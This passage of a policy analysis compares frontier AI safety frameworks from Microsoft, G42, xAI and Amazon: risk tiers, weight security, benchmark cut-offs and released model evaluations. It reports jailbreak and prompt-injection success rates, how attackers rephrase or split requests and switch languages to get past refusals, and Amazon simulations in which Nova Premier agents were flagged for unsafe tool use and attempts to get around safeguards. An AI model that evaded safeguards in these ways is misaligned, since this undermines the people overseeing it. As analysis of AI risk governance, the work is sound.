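Microsoft's tables set the same requirement for High and Critical models before release, "further review and mitigations required". Both must have their rating lowered to Low or Medium. Neither rating stops development. Microsoft pauses only when it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk, which could happen at either level. OpenAI's original rule was stricter because it barred further development of a model that was still Critical after safeguards.

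High and Critical models differ in how Microsoft guards their weights. For a High model, it aims to protect the weights from most cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders. It encrypts them, limits access mainly to core researchers and the safety and security teams, and has specialists try to steal them. For a Critical model, Microsoft promises the highest level of security but has not settled on the measures, which "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because the weights are such a large file, these limits could make copying them take a very long time, even for a thief with access to the network.

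Microsoft bases security on the pre-mitigation rating, which makes sense because somebody who steals the weights can remove many of the safeguards. But the High security standard does not aim to stop governments. On the weapons scale, a model is High if it meaningfully helps experts to develop and deliver a novel weapon, and state weapons programmes are among the groups with enough experts and money to do this. Microsoft therefore offers the least assurance against some of the people who could do the most with a stolen High model.

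### When a refusal counts as low capability

On the weapons scale, a model is Low if it "does not respond to queries" about developing and delivering a weapon. This confuses a model's capability with its tendency to refuse. If two models have learned the same microbiology but Microsoft has trained one of them to refuse dangerous questions, the refusing model is Low by this wording even if the other is High.

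This is reasonable for the post-mitigation rating, which should reflect safeguards such as refusal training. But Microsoft uses the same table for the pre-mitigation rating. If developers build in refusals during training, testers could see only refusals, rate the model Low and give it only baseline security. A thief could then remove the refusals by fine-tuning and have a model with High capabilities.

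Microsoft's testing rules should prevent this mistake. Testers have to draw out a model's full capabilities, and fine-tuning it to do well on the dangerous task would normally remove its refusals. The accuracy of the first rating therefore depends on how well testers draw out those capabilities.

A refusal under ordinary questioning is also weak evidence of what a determined user can get. Microsoft AI (2026), the company's model-building division, tested its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 with about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, messages written to get around a model's refusals. Simple one-step tricks worked 4.4 percent of the time, but attacks that adapted to the model's answers worked 26.8 percent of the time. Adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked about as often, at 25.1 percent. The prompts covered many kinds of harm, so the figures do not measure how often the model would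 help with weapons. Testers also found that the model would produce content in Yoruba, Telugu, Burmese and other languages that it reliably refused to produce in English. Further training closed much of that gap.

### The 2026 revision

Microsoft released the second version, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), in February 2026, after the European Union finished its code of practice for general-purpose AI and California and New York passed laws on frontier models. It keeps the level tables, the promise to pause and the requirement to get down to Low or Medium. It mainly changes which models Microsoft tests and how often.

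| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that enter | Those with actual or expected frontier capabilities, or more than 10²⁶ operations of pre-training | Those subject to frontier rules under EU, California or New York law, and substantially fine-tuned models |
| Benchmark tests | At least every six months | At least every six months, with an extra round after post-training |
| Deeper assessment | At least every six months | Again only if the model's risk profile changes materially |
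| Dangers tracked | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Loss of control and harmful manipulation added, without levels |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

The new entry rule is stricter on compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure. Microsoft also tests any model, including another company's, that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it does not know the original compute, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold.

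But Microsoft also dropped its own capability test for deciding which models the framework covers. An unusually capable model trained with little compute is now included only if the law covers it. At the same time, Microsoft removed its definition of "frontier capabilities", although a model must still show them before Microsoft carries out the deeper assessment. Microsoft may still apply the old definition, but without a published one, nobody outside the company can know what benchmark result would lead to a rating.

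The less frequent deeper assessments are easier to defend, because a second test of an unchanged model after six months may find little, and Microsoft still repeats the benchmarks. But users may discover better ways to prompt the model or connect it to new tools, and Microsoft's examples of a material change, such as new fine-tuning, do not clearly cover this.

For loss of control and manipulation, Microsoft is still researching how to test models and how much risk to accept. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the framework was updated to "address loss of control risks", but the framework has no levels for these risks, so no finding about a model yet triggers any action. The autonomy scale measures how much work a model can do alone, not whether people can still stop it. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) separately presents a draft code of conduct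 for how Microsoft's models should behave.

A smaller change is that the 2026 version no longer mentions automated checks on a model's written reasoning, which Microsoft listed in 2025 among the monitoring methods it would use where appropriate. The 2026 version has more detail on investigating serious incidents, reporting them to regulators, and using outside testers. Experts inside Microsoft who do not work on developing the model decide whether to bring in outside testers, and Microsoft discloses what the testers did where applicable.

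### Microsoft's models and the missing ratings

Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, though it may withhold commercially sensitive information or details that could help an attacker. It gave no classification when it described the testing of two models released in 2026.

The first is MAI-Thinking-1, from June. Microsoft AI's red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, tested it in more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 policy areas. But the company declared structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift "out of scope for this release". It therefore measured mainly how the model responds to harmful requests, which gave it little basis for a pre-mitigation rating. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* has no rating either and refers readers to the technical report for safety information.

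MAI-Thinking-1 may simply have been too small to need one. IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI models explained* gives it 35 billion active parameters, the part of the model that works on any one piece of text, and 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

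This is about a sixteenth of Microsoft's old figure and below the European one, although later stages of training would add to it. Microsoft AI also wrote that the model does not lead the field, so it would probably not have shown a significant jump on the benchmarks. Microsoft may therefore have no rating to publish. But it did not give this as the reason, and outsiders cannot tell whether the model never needed a rating or Microsoft kept the rating private.

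The second model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, helps companies find and fix flaws in their software. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes much more testing for dangerous capabilities. In a sealed-off network, Microsoft's red team tested whether the model could write malware, find flaws in critical infrastructure, develop complete exploits and carry out long, multi-step tasks. An automated system then attacked its safeguards, drawing on more than a million jailbreak conversations, and security experts tried the model in realistic work. An independent assessor reported no critical-severity findings, but severity here refers to the individual problems the assessor found and is not a rating of the model on Microsoft's scale.

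The published scores do not show whether the model's capability level is Medium or High. Working alone, the model solved none of the ExploitGym tasks, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had solved five. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether an AI agent can exploit real flaws in web applications. A model that fails to build difficult exploits but can exploit some web applications could be Medium, or High if that ability meaningfully helps an unskilled attacker do serious damage. Microsoft restricts the model to approved customers and to use inside its own scanning system, which is a sensible precaution at either level.

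A more capable model, MAI-Base-2, will be a better test of the promise. Microsoft announced in October 2026 that it had finished pre-training the model, which has 80 billion active parameters. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that it outperforms the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the compute to train. By the same rule of thumb, MAI-Base-2 would need about 208 trillion tokens to pass 10²⁶ operations but only 21 trillion to pass 10²⁵. If Microsoft used at least as much text as for MAI-Thinking-1, the model passes the European threshold of 10²⁵ but may well fall short of Microsoft's old threshold of 10²⁶. The 2025 compute trigger could therefore have missed a model that Microsoft considers better than OpenAI's, although the capability test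 would have caught it.

### G42's two scales

G42 worked on its framework with METR and the non-profit SaferAI. Microsoft uses one rating to decide both release and security, while G42 has a separate scale for each. G42's deployment levels set the precautions against misuse of a model through its products, and its security levels set those against theft of the model. G42 summarises the levels on its website as follows.

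| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for minimal risks | No significant security risk, so the model could be open-source |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filters on users' requests, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming, adversarial testing, release in phases | Encryption, access that needs more than one person's approval, checks on every user and device |
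| 4 | Maximum safety protocols for high-stakes models | Maximum security measures |

Separate scales for misuse and theft are useful because the two dangers need different precautions. Encrypting a model's weights helps prevent theft, but a paying customer could still ask the model about anthrax. Filtering users' requests addresses that risk but does not protect the weights. Separate scales also allow a model to have a different level on each. If G42 offered a model with dangerous biological knowledge only to a few vetted hospitals, it might need little monitoring of its users but would still need strong protection against theft.

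G42's levels describe what it will do, and separate capability thresholds define what a model must be capable of before G42 does it. METR quotes the two thresholds in the full document, one for biological threats and one for cyberattacks. Their wording is almost identical, and each is met when a model's capabilities "could facilitate" threats of that kind. Taken literally, this is a very low bar, because a model that explains how viruses spread could facilitate a biological threat. The thresholds also don't distinguish models that need level 3 from those for which level 2 is enough. Microsoft's definitions are vague in places, but they separate helping an expert from helping a novice.

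G42's descriptions of its coverage differ too. Its summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions, but its press release on PR Newswire said the framework already had clear thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks". The list that METR quotes from the full document supports the summary.

The press release also describes milder responses than the full framework, which includes the halting conditions that METR recorded. In the release, G42 says it will add safeguards, change the system's behaviour or limit deployment if a model approaches a threshold. Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* that the deployment measures apply to products G42 offers externally. A model that the company uses only internally would therefore be covered mainly by the security scale.

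### The comparison with biosafety levels

G42's four numbered levels look like the biosafety levels that inspired Anthropic's, and the comparison helps show how G42 and Microsoft differ. Laboratories sort microbes into risk groups by how dangerous they are, and sort rooms, equipment and working practices into biosafety levels. At level 1, staff can handle harmless strains of *E. coli* on an open bench. Tuberculosis bacteria generally require level 3, which has controlled airflow and two sets of doors. Ebola requires level 4, where staff use airtight cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

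Microsoft's levels resemble the risk groups because they describe the hazard, while G42's resemble the biosafety levels because they describe the precautions. A laboratory needs both scales and a way to match them. A microbe in risk group 3 usually calls for biosafety level 3, but staff adjust this for the planned work, since growing large quantities of a microbe is riskier than testing a single sample. Microsoft links its capability levels to precautions but has not finished defining those for its Critical level. G42 defines levels of precautions but says little publicly about which models require each level.

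Biosafety levels address accidental exposure and escape, and laboratories handle theft separately, under biosecurity. G42's pairing goes further by including a security scale, which corresponds to biosecurity and gives theft the same weight as misuse.

The analogy with biosafety levels is weakest on the evidence used to assign a level. Doctors know from past infections how dangerous tuberculosis is, but a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and a poor result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A model can also become more capable when someone gives it better tools, whereas a laboratory's equipment does not change how dangerous a bacterium is. Finally, public health authorities set biosafety levels, while G42 wrote its own levels and applies them to its own models.

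G42 promised annual external reviews and transparency reports, and set up a governance board under Andrew Jackson, its chief responsible AI officer. It allowed six months for basic security and governance and another six for the operational safeguards, so both should have been in place by February 2026 if the work began when the framework was published. In May 2026, G42 still offered the framework on its website without mentioning a revision.

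G42 does not appear to have published a deployment or security level for any of its models. Its public leaderboard of AI vulnerabilities, which Fast Company Middle East described as built on the company's own safety tests, ranks models but does not assign them levels under the framework. Outsiders can infer a level only when G42 releases a model's weights. Access controls and encryption cannot protect weights that anyone can download, so security level 1 is the only level compatible with open release. If G42 is following its own framework, it must have judged any model it releases this way to be at level 1.

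## xAI: benchmark cut-offs in place of levels

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, planned to use test scores where Microsoft and G42 use verbal definitions. The draft *Risk Management Framework* that xAI published on 10 February 2025 has no tiers. For misuse, it lists six benchmark tests, each with a maximum score, and xAI would consider Grok's safeguards adequate only if the model stayed within the limits. A model over a limit would need better safeguards before general release, though xAI could still offer it to selected partners or government agencies.

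The limits were placeholders. xAI wrote each one as "X%" with an example figure beside it, and planned to choose the real benchmarks and thresholds in a later version, due within three months. The draft also had example thresholds for honesty and for a model's values, but those concern loss of control.

### Which models and requests the draft covered

xAI expected the draft to apply only to future models "not currently in development". This excluded more than it might seem. In a data disclosure attached to the December 2025 version of the framework, xAI (2025) lists when it began training each of its main models. Grok 3 and Grok 4 both date from about September 2024, five months before the draft. The first model on the list to begin training after the draft was Grok 4.1, in about May 2025, and xAI had replaced the draft by the time it released that model in November. If these dates are right,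 the draft never applied to any model on the list while it was in force.

The draft's trigger for special concern applies to users' requests rather than to models. Grok would apply "heightened safeguards" to any request with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of leading to large-scale violence, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. xAI was particularly concerned with requests that risked more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from such weapons or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It did not specify how likely such harm would have to be for the risk to count as non-trivial.

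Vetted users, such as outside safety auditors, could still get answers to dangerous requests. When xAI reissued the draft on 20 February, it kept the benchmark cut-offs and added a second exemption for information that anyone can easily find, such as through an internet search.

### The six cut-offs

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example cut-off | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical laboratory work in virology | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best models of January 2025 |
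| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench | Multiple-choice questions on repairing a faulty laboratory protocol | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, without answer options | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | 40 professional-level security exercises | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024, with ten attempts |
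| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous cyber knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

Every example cut-off is below its reference score. The VCT cut-off of 15 percent is about two-thirds of what virologists scored on questions in their own specialities, and less than half of what the best models scored. One of those models would have had to score more than 20 points lower to pass. On WMDP-Bio, GPT-4, which was already two years old, would have had to score 17 points lower.

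The cut-offs are not equally strict. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25 percent. The 65 percent cut-off is 40 points above that, and GPT-4 scored 57 points above it. xAI's later model cards, which report test results, give a human baseline of 61 percent for WMDP-Bio. A model just under the WMDP cut-off could outscore the people who took the test, while a model just under the VCT cut-off would do worse than an expert. xAI did not explain how it chose any of the examples.

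### How refusals lower the score

Meta and Microsoft add safeguards when a model's test results without them are dangerous. xAI's cut-offs instead set the level to which safeguards must reduce Grok's performance, so the test makes sense only with the safeguards on. Because a refused question earns no marks, a capable model can pass by refusing to answer.

Suppose a model would get 35.4 percent on the VCT if it answered everything. If it refuses a share *r* of the questions, spread evenly across easy and hard ones, it passes when

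35.4 × (1 − *r*) < 15, or *r* > 0.58

The model can pass by refusing 58 percent of the questions and answering the rest as well as before. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would pass WMDP-Bio by refusing 21 percent.

A strong model that refuses many questions can get the same VCT score as a weaker model that answers every question but gets only 15 percent right. The difference between them matters if somebody steals the weights, because a thief can remove refusals more easily than add missing knowledge. Unlike Microsoft, xAI did not plan to rate models before safeguards are applied. Its draft sets one security standard for every model, enough to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state.

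WMDP is also poorly suited to this method. Its questions are proxies, written to test for hazardous knowledge without being hazardous themselves, so a filter that blocked only dangerous requests would let most of them through. To get Grok under 65 percent, xAI might have had to make it refuse ordinary biology questions or remove the knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives a WMDP-Bio score of 90.9 percent with safeguards on, which suggests the safeguards barely affected the result. But the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) repeats the figure among results measured without safeguards unless otherwise stated, so it is unclear which description is right.

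### Whether a pass means anything

A low benchmark score is weak evidence that safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Benchmark questions are worded plainly, but an attacker can rephrase a request, hide its purpose or divide a task into parts that look harmless. A better test would have skilled red-teamers try to get dangerous help from the model. The safeguards would pass only if the red-teamers failed, or had to work so hard that using the model saved them no effort. xAI promised red-teaming by its own staff and outsiders, but none of the thresholds depended on the results.

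Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, refused every dangerous request in xAI's own biology and chemistry tests. The outside evaluator LatchBio gave it 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but hid a hazard in attached data or mislabelled files. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that the model refused only 59.2 percent of these, though no other model tested was more reliable at spotting them.

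The best defence of cut-offs is that people can check them. Experts may never agree on whether a model gives "meaningful uplift", but they can run a benchmark and compare the score with 15 percent. xAI's cut-offs apply with safeguards on, so an outsider could test the product that xAI sells, whereas checking Microsoft's pre-mitigation rating would require access to a model without its safeguards. xAI would have to explain a failure, although a pass would not prove that Grok was safe.

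Such checks would have required xAI to publish final numbers and a fixed testing method. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 60 percent on the VCT's text questions through the API and 71 percent through the consumer version. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists Grok 4's score as 55 percent. With a cut-off of 65 percent, whether Grok 4 passed would have depended on the testing method.

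### Release despite a failed benchmark

The draft ends with an exception. xAI thought the expected benefits of a particular type of release could conceivably outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. It gave the example of a model with a high risk of some kinds of cyber misuse, which might be worth releasing if it helped defenders more than attackers or otherwise reduced the total number of catastrophes.

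This exception is reasonable for cybersecurity, where criminals and the companies that patch software use the same skill to find flaws. It is harder to justify for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than patching software. But xAI did not restrict the exception to cybersecurity. It also did not specify who would weigh the benefits, what evidence they would need, or whether xAI would announce that it had used the exception.

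Under xAI's draft, benefits could make up for a failed test, whereas Microsoft treats them only as an extra condition for release. An outsider who found that Grok exceeded a cut-off therefore could not conclude that xAI had broken its own rules. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which rules out deploying a model whose risk stays above the threshold and makes no allowance for benefits.

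### The August 2025 version

xAI missed its deadline of 10 May 2025. The Midas Project noticed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported it three days later. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but according to Fortune (2025) he gave no details of the results. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, urged xAI to publish its evaluations and strengthen the draft.

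The new framework and the Grok 4 model card are both dated 20 August, more than three months after the deadline. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the February draft as mostly placeholders and considers the August version six months late under the Seoul commitments.

In this version, xAI (2025) removed all six example cut-offs instead of finalising them. It dropped LAB-Bench and kept the other benchmarks without cut-offs. The only numerical threshold for misuse was a new one, which required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. xAI also described five critical steps towards a weapon where its filters would block help: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding how to alter a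 pathogen, and laboratory methods.

xAI set no threshold for cyberattacks. It relied on Grok's general training to refuse criminal requests, because outside testers had found its models weaker than a human professional at realistic attacks. It set none for nuclear and radiological weapons either, on the grounds that governments already control the necessary information and materials.

The new threshold is based on how often Grok answers, not on how often it is right, as the old cut-offs were. This avoids the problem with WMDP, because Grok is supposed to refuse the new questions. But the question set is private, so outsiders can no longer run the test.

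The limit of 1 in 20 is also less protective than it sounds. Suppose Grok answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted questions at random, and an attacker needs one answer for each of the five steps. If the attacker asks once at each step, the chance of getting all five answers is

0.05⁵ ≈ 1 in 3 million

If the attacker tries 20 versions of each question, the chance of at least one answer at a given step is

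1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and the chance of succeeding at all five steps is about 11 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and five answers do not make a weapon. But the calculation shows that the protection depends heavily on whether xAI notices a persistent attacker and closes the account, which the threshold does not measure.

A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that xAI had not disclosed whether it met the limit. The post called such thresholds "near-meaningless" because compliance is little evidence of safety.

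xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, published in November 2025, gives more relevant figures. The filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions and no chemistry questions when testers asked them directly. It missed 20 percent in biology and 12 percent in chemistry when testers used prompt injection, which adds instructions designed to defeat the safeguards. Grok may refuse some questions that the filter misses, so its answer rates may be lower. Still, the model could easily have met the limit for direct questions and exceeded it for disguised ones, and the framework does not specify which kind of question counts.

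xAI also disclosed in November that its earlier tests of refusals had mistakenly used only the English prompts. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent of a broader set of harmful requests, depending on whether it reasoned before responding.

### The last number disappears

| Version | Misuse benchmarks named | Misuse threshold | Exception for benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
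| February 2025 (draft) | VCT, WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench, Cybench | Six example cut-offs | Yes |
| August 2025 | The same without LAB-Bench | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Yes, but the example now involves release only to "certain trusted parties" |
| December 2025 | Same as August | Same as August | Same as August |
| June 2026 | None | None published | No |

In August, xAI also dropped the rule that safeguards are adequate only if Grok stays within the thresholds. In its place, xAI wrote that the safeguards needed "may depend" on benchmark results.

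The December version has a new name, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and uses California's legal definition of a catastrophe instead of xAI's own. The threshold changed from 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the $1 billion figure stayed the same. xAI repeated its promise to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

Six months later, xAI (2026) removed its only benchmark cut-off for misuse. Under the June 2026 version, xAI estimates the probability and severity of each harm, reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the first version to mention risk tiers, but xAI does not define them or say how many there are.

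Some of the changes are improvements. xAI now promises to release a model, and to continue developing it, only if the risks are acceptable. It has also removed the exception for benefits, but that exception mattered only because there were cut-offs to override. xAI now makes an overall judgement with no published limit, so it could give weight to a model's benefits without anyone outside the company knowing.

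### Grok's scores against the first cut-offs

The table compares xAI's published scores with the February examples. All figures are percentages. The scores are for models without safeguards, although this is uncertain for Grok 4.5's WMDP scores. A dash means that xAI's model card has no comparable score.

| Benchmark | Example cut-off | Grok 4 (August 2025) | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) |
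|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15 | 60 | 61 | 54 | 65.5 | 67.4 |
| WMDP-Bio | 65 | 87 | 87 | 91 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 50 | 76 | 79 | 79 | – | – |
| BioLP-bench | 20 | 47 | 37 | – | – | – |
| Cybench | 30 | 43 | 39 | 53 | – | – |
| WMDP-Cyber | 50 | 79 | 84 | 91 | 83.2 | 90.1 |

Every score is above its example cut-off. This does not mean that xAI broke its rules, because the cut-offs were only examples and applied to models with safeguards on. With safeguards on, Grok 4.6 would have had to refuse about 78 percent of the VCT questions to score under 15 percent.

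xAI's reading of such scores has also changed. In August 2025, it described Grok 4's expert-level biology as its "area of highest concern". A year later, Grok 4.6 scored higher on both the VCT and WMDP-Bio than the developer version of Grok 4, but xAI reported that the new model was below the framework's safety thresholds, with limited uplift for someone already trained. The model card cites the June 2026 framework as the document that defines these thresholds, but the framework contains no such numbers. If there is a threshold on the VCT, it must be above 67.4 percent, more than four times the original example and three times the score of expert virologists.

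For cyberattacks, xAI has compared Grok with competing models. Grok 4.20 solved 53 percent of Cybench, well above the example cut-off of 30 percent, but xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase risk because it did not exceed the current frontier. As with Meta's original test, a dangerous capability counts for less once a competitor has it. xAI has since reported results on CyberGym instead, where Grok 4.6 reproduced 79.7 percent of the known vulnerabilities, about as many as GPT-5.5. In the June 2026 framework, xAI acknowledges that frontier models can already give meaningful uplift in developing exploits and carrying out attacks, which could be enough for a High rating on Microsoft's scale.

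xAI does not seem to have dropped the 1-in-20 limit because Grok was failing it. Two weeks after the June framework took effect, xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, reported that Grok 4.5 had refused 97.9 percent of dangerous biology questions and 96.7 percent of dangerous chemistry questions. If these resemble the questions in the older set, Grok 4.5 would have passed.

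## Amazon: one critical threshold for each danger

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 sets one Critical Capability Threshold for each of three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and automated AI research. There are no graded levels within each danger. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon will not release it without adequate safeguards.

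### The three definitions

| Danger | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Weapons | Teach interactively at an expert's level, with enough uplift for a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably |
| Cyberattacks | Give a moderately skilled attacker enough uplift to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate the making and use of exploits |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the work of building and deploying frontier models that will pose severe risk |

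In the first two definitions, the uplift has to be "material" and go beyond what other public research and tools offer. Each definition has several conditions, and a model has to meet all of them.

The weapons threshold concerns help for a "non-subject matter expert". A model that helped a trained microbiologist make a pathogen more dangerous would stay below it, though Microsoft could rate the same model High or Critical. The phrase covers both a chemistry graduate who has never worked with nerve agents and someone with no scientific training. If a model could guide only the graduate, Amazon would have to decide whether that met the threshold.

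Amazon gives no success rate for "reliably". Suppose a model gives any group of novices a 10 percent chance of making and using a weapon. Few people would call that reliable. But if ten groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Reliability matters a great deal to someone buying a product. It matters less to the public when one success could kill thousands of people.

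For cyberattacks, Amazon's example of a moderately skilled attacker is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. The threshold requires new vulnerabilities, so a model that attacked hospitals through old, unpatched flaws would not meet it.

"Fully automating" is the most demanding condition. A model that did 95 percent of a laboratory's research while a few people chose the projects would stay below the threshold, even if research went many times faster. The threshold roughly matches Microsoft's Critical level for autonomy, and Amazon has no equivalent of the High level below it.

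### From testing to release

Amazon begins with what it calls maximal capability evaluations, which are meant to find the most a model can do. It uses benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies during training and before release. It tests a released model again before any major update that could make it meaningfully more capable.

If a model reaches a threshold, the testers report this to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Amazon then adds safety measures, such as filters on questions and answers, and security measures to protect the model's weights. A second round of tests, the safeguards evaluation, checks whether these measures are adequate, for example whether malicious users can still reliably access the dangerous capability. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and use the second evaluation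 to decide whether to release the model.

This sequence avoids a problem in Meta's and Microsoft's first frameworks, where a model's safeguards could affect its pre-safeguard rating. Under Amazon's rules, a filter can make a model safe enough to release but cannot move it back below the threshold.

If safeguards are inadequate, Amazon's framework requires only that the company not deploy the model. The framework does not require Amazon to stop training the model or using it internally, although companies promised at Seoul not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below the threshold.

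This may be tolerable for weapons and cyberattacks if the weights are secure, because criminals would have no access to the model. It makes little sense for automated AI research, which is the closest the framework comes to covering loss of control. Amazon tracks automated research because a model that replaced its researchers could speed up the development of other models with dangerous skills, and Amazon could do all of that development without releasing anything.

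Amazon's public statements have the same emphasis. In September 2026, a spokesperson told Reuters that AI laboratories should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but did not call for slower development, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish frameworks that also assess catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If the law covers Amazon, the company would need to add this assessment to its February 2025 framework.

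### Nova Premier

Amazon first published a full test against the thresholds in July 2025. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) assessed Nova Premier, then the company's most capable multimodal model, and found it below all three.

In the weapons tests, the model did slightly better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and much better on repairing faulty laboratory protocols. The consultancy Nemesys Insights then asked it 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer blind, on scales of 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety.

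Nova Premier refused 17 percent of the questions outright and partly deflected another 18 percent. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 (61 percent) of those the experts had said it should definitely refuse. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this "limited exploratory analysis" that the model routinely showed a capability that was necessary, but not sufficient, for reaching the biological part of the threshold.

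The exercise was not an uplift study, because it had no comparison group without the model. Under the two-state design, a model below the threshold does not have to refuse any particular share of dangerous questions, so Amazon could release one that answered most of the questions the experts wanted it to refuse.

Nova Premier showed more knowledge of cyberattacks than Nova Pro but solved no more of the 40 public security exercises used to test them. It could unpack a compressed program and find the hidden text inside, but on harder exercises it usually described the right attack without completing it. Amazon's own security teams also tried to get it to write malware that would evade detection and to find since-patched flaws in old versions of open-source software. The teams judged that its refusals and filters met the requirements.

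For automated AI research, the model attempted tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. One task required it to repair a language model with a corrupted component. It worked out much of the damaged model's structure, but the version it submitted crashed. METR examined transcripts from six tasks and found every solution either broken or materially worse than the reference solution. METR concluded that the model had not reached the threshold and that better prompting or modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to change this.

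Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed, with access to realistic tools. Automated judges looked for behaviour such as unsafe tool use and attempts to get around safeguards. They flagged 32.2 percent of the Nova Premier agents for review, compared with 17.4 percent for Nova Pro. Amazon's reviewers decided that none of this behaviour reached a threshold, which is unsurprising because the thresholds measure capabilities and most of the flags concerned the model's tendencies.

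### Nova 2.0 Lite

The second evaluation is dated 27 January 2026, after the model had become generally available. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) again found the model below all three thresholds. The table gives the main scores from both evaluations, in percent, beside the example cut-offs from xAI's first draft.

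| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | xAI's example cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 82 | 84 | 82 | 65 |
| WMDP-Chem | 63 | 66 | 71 | – |
| ProtocolQA | 34 | 48 | 49 | 50 |
| BioLP-bench | 10–11 | 23 | 24 | 20 |
| VCT | 15 | 30 | 29 | 15 |
| Cybench, without guidance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Cybench, with guidance | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | – |

On these figures, Nova 2.0 Lite would have missed xAI's cut-offs on three of the four biology benchmarks and met them on ProtocolQA and Cybench. The comparison is rough, because xAI meant its cut-offs for models with safeguards on, but it shows that the same model could fail several of one company's tests and still be comfortably below another company's threshold.

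Nemesys ran a much larger study this time, with nearly 800 participants. It judged the model below the overall weapons threshold but found "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics. Krishna and colleagues do not report how large the uplift was.

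The word "overall" is a problem, because Amazon's definition refers to a single weapon of any of the four kinds. A model that enabled a non-expert to build a radiological weapon would reach the threshold even if it were useless for the other three. The verdict may still be right, since better planning is far from reliably producing and deploying a weapon. But better planning is hard to reconcile with the evaluation's conclusion that the model gives no material uplift for weaponisation.

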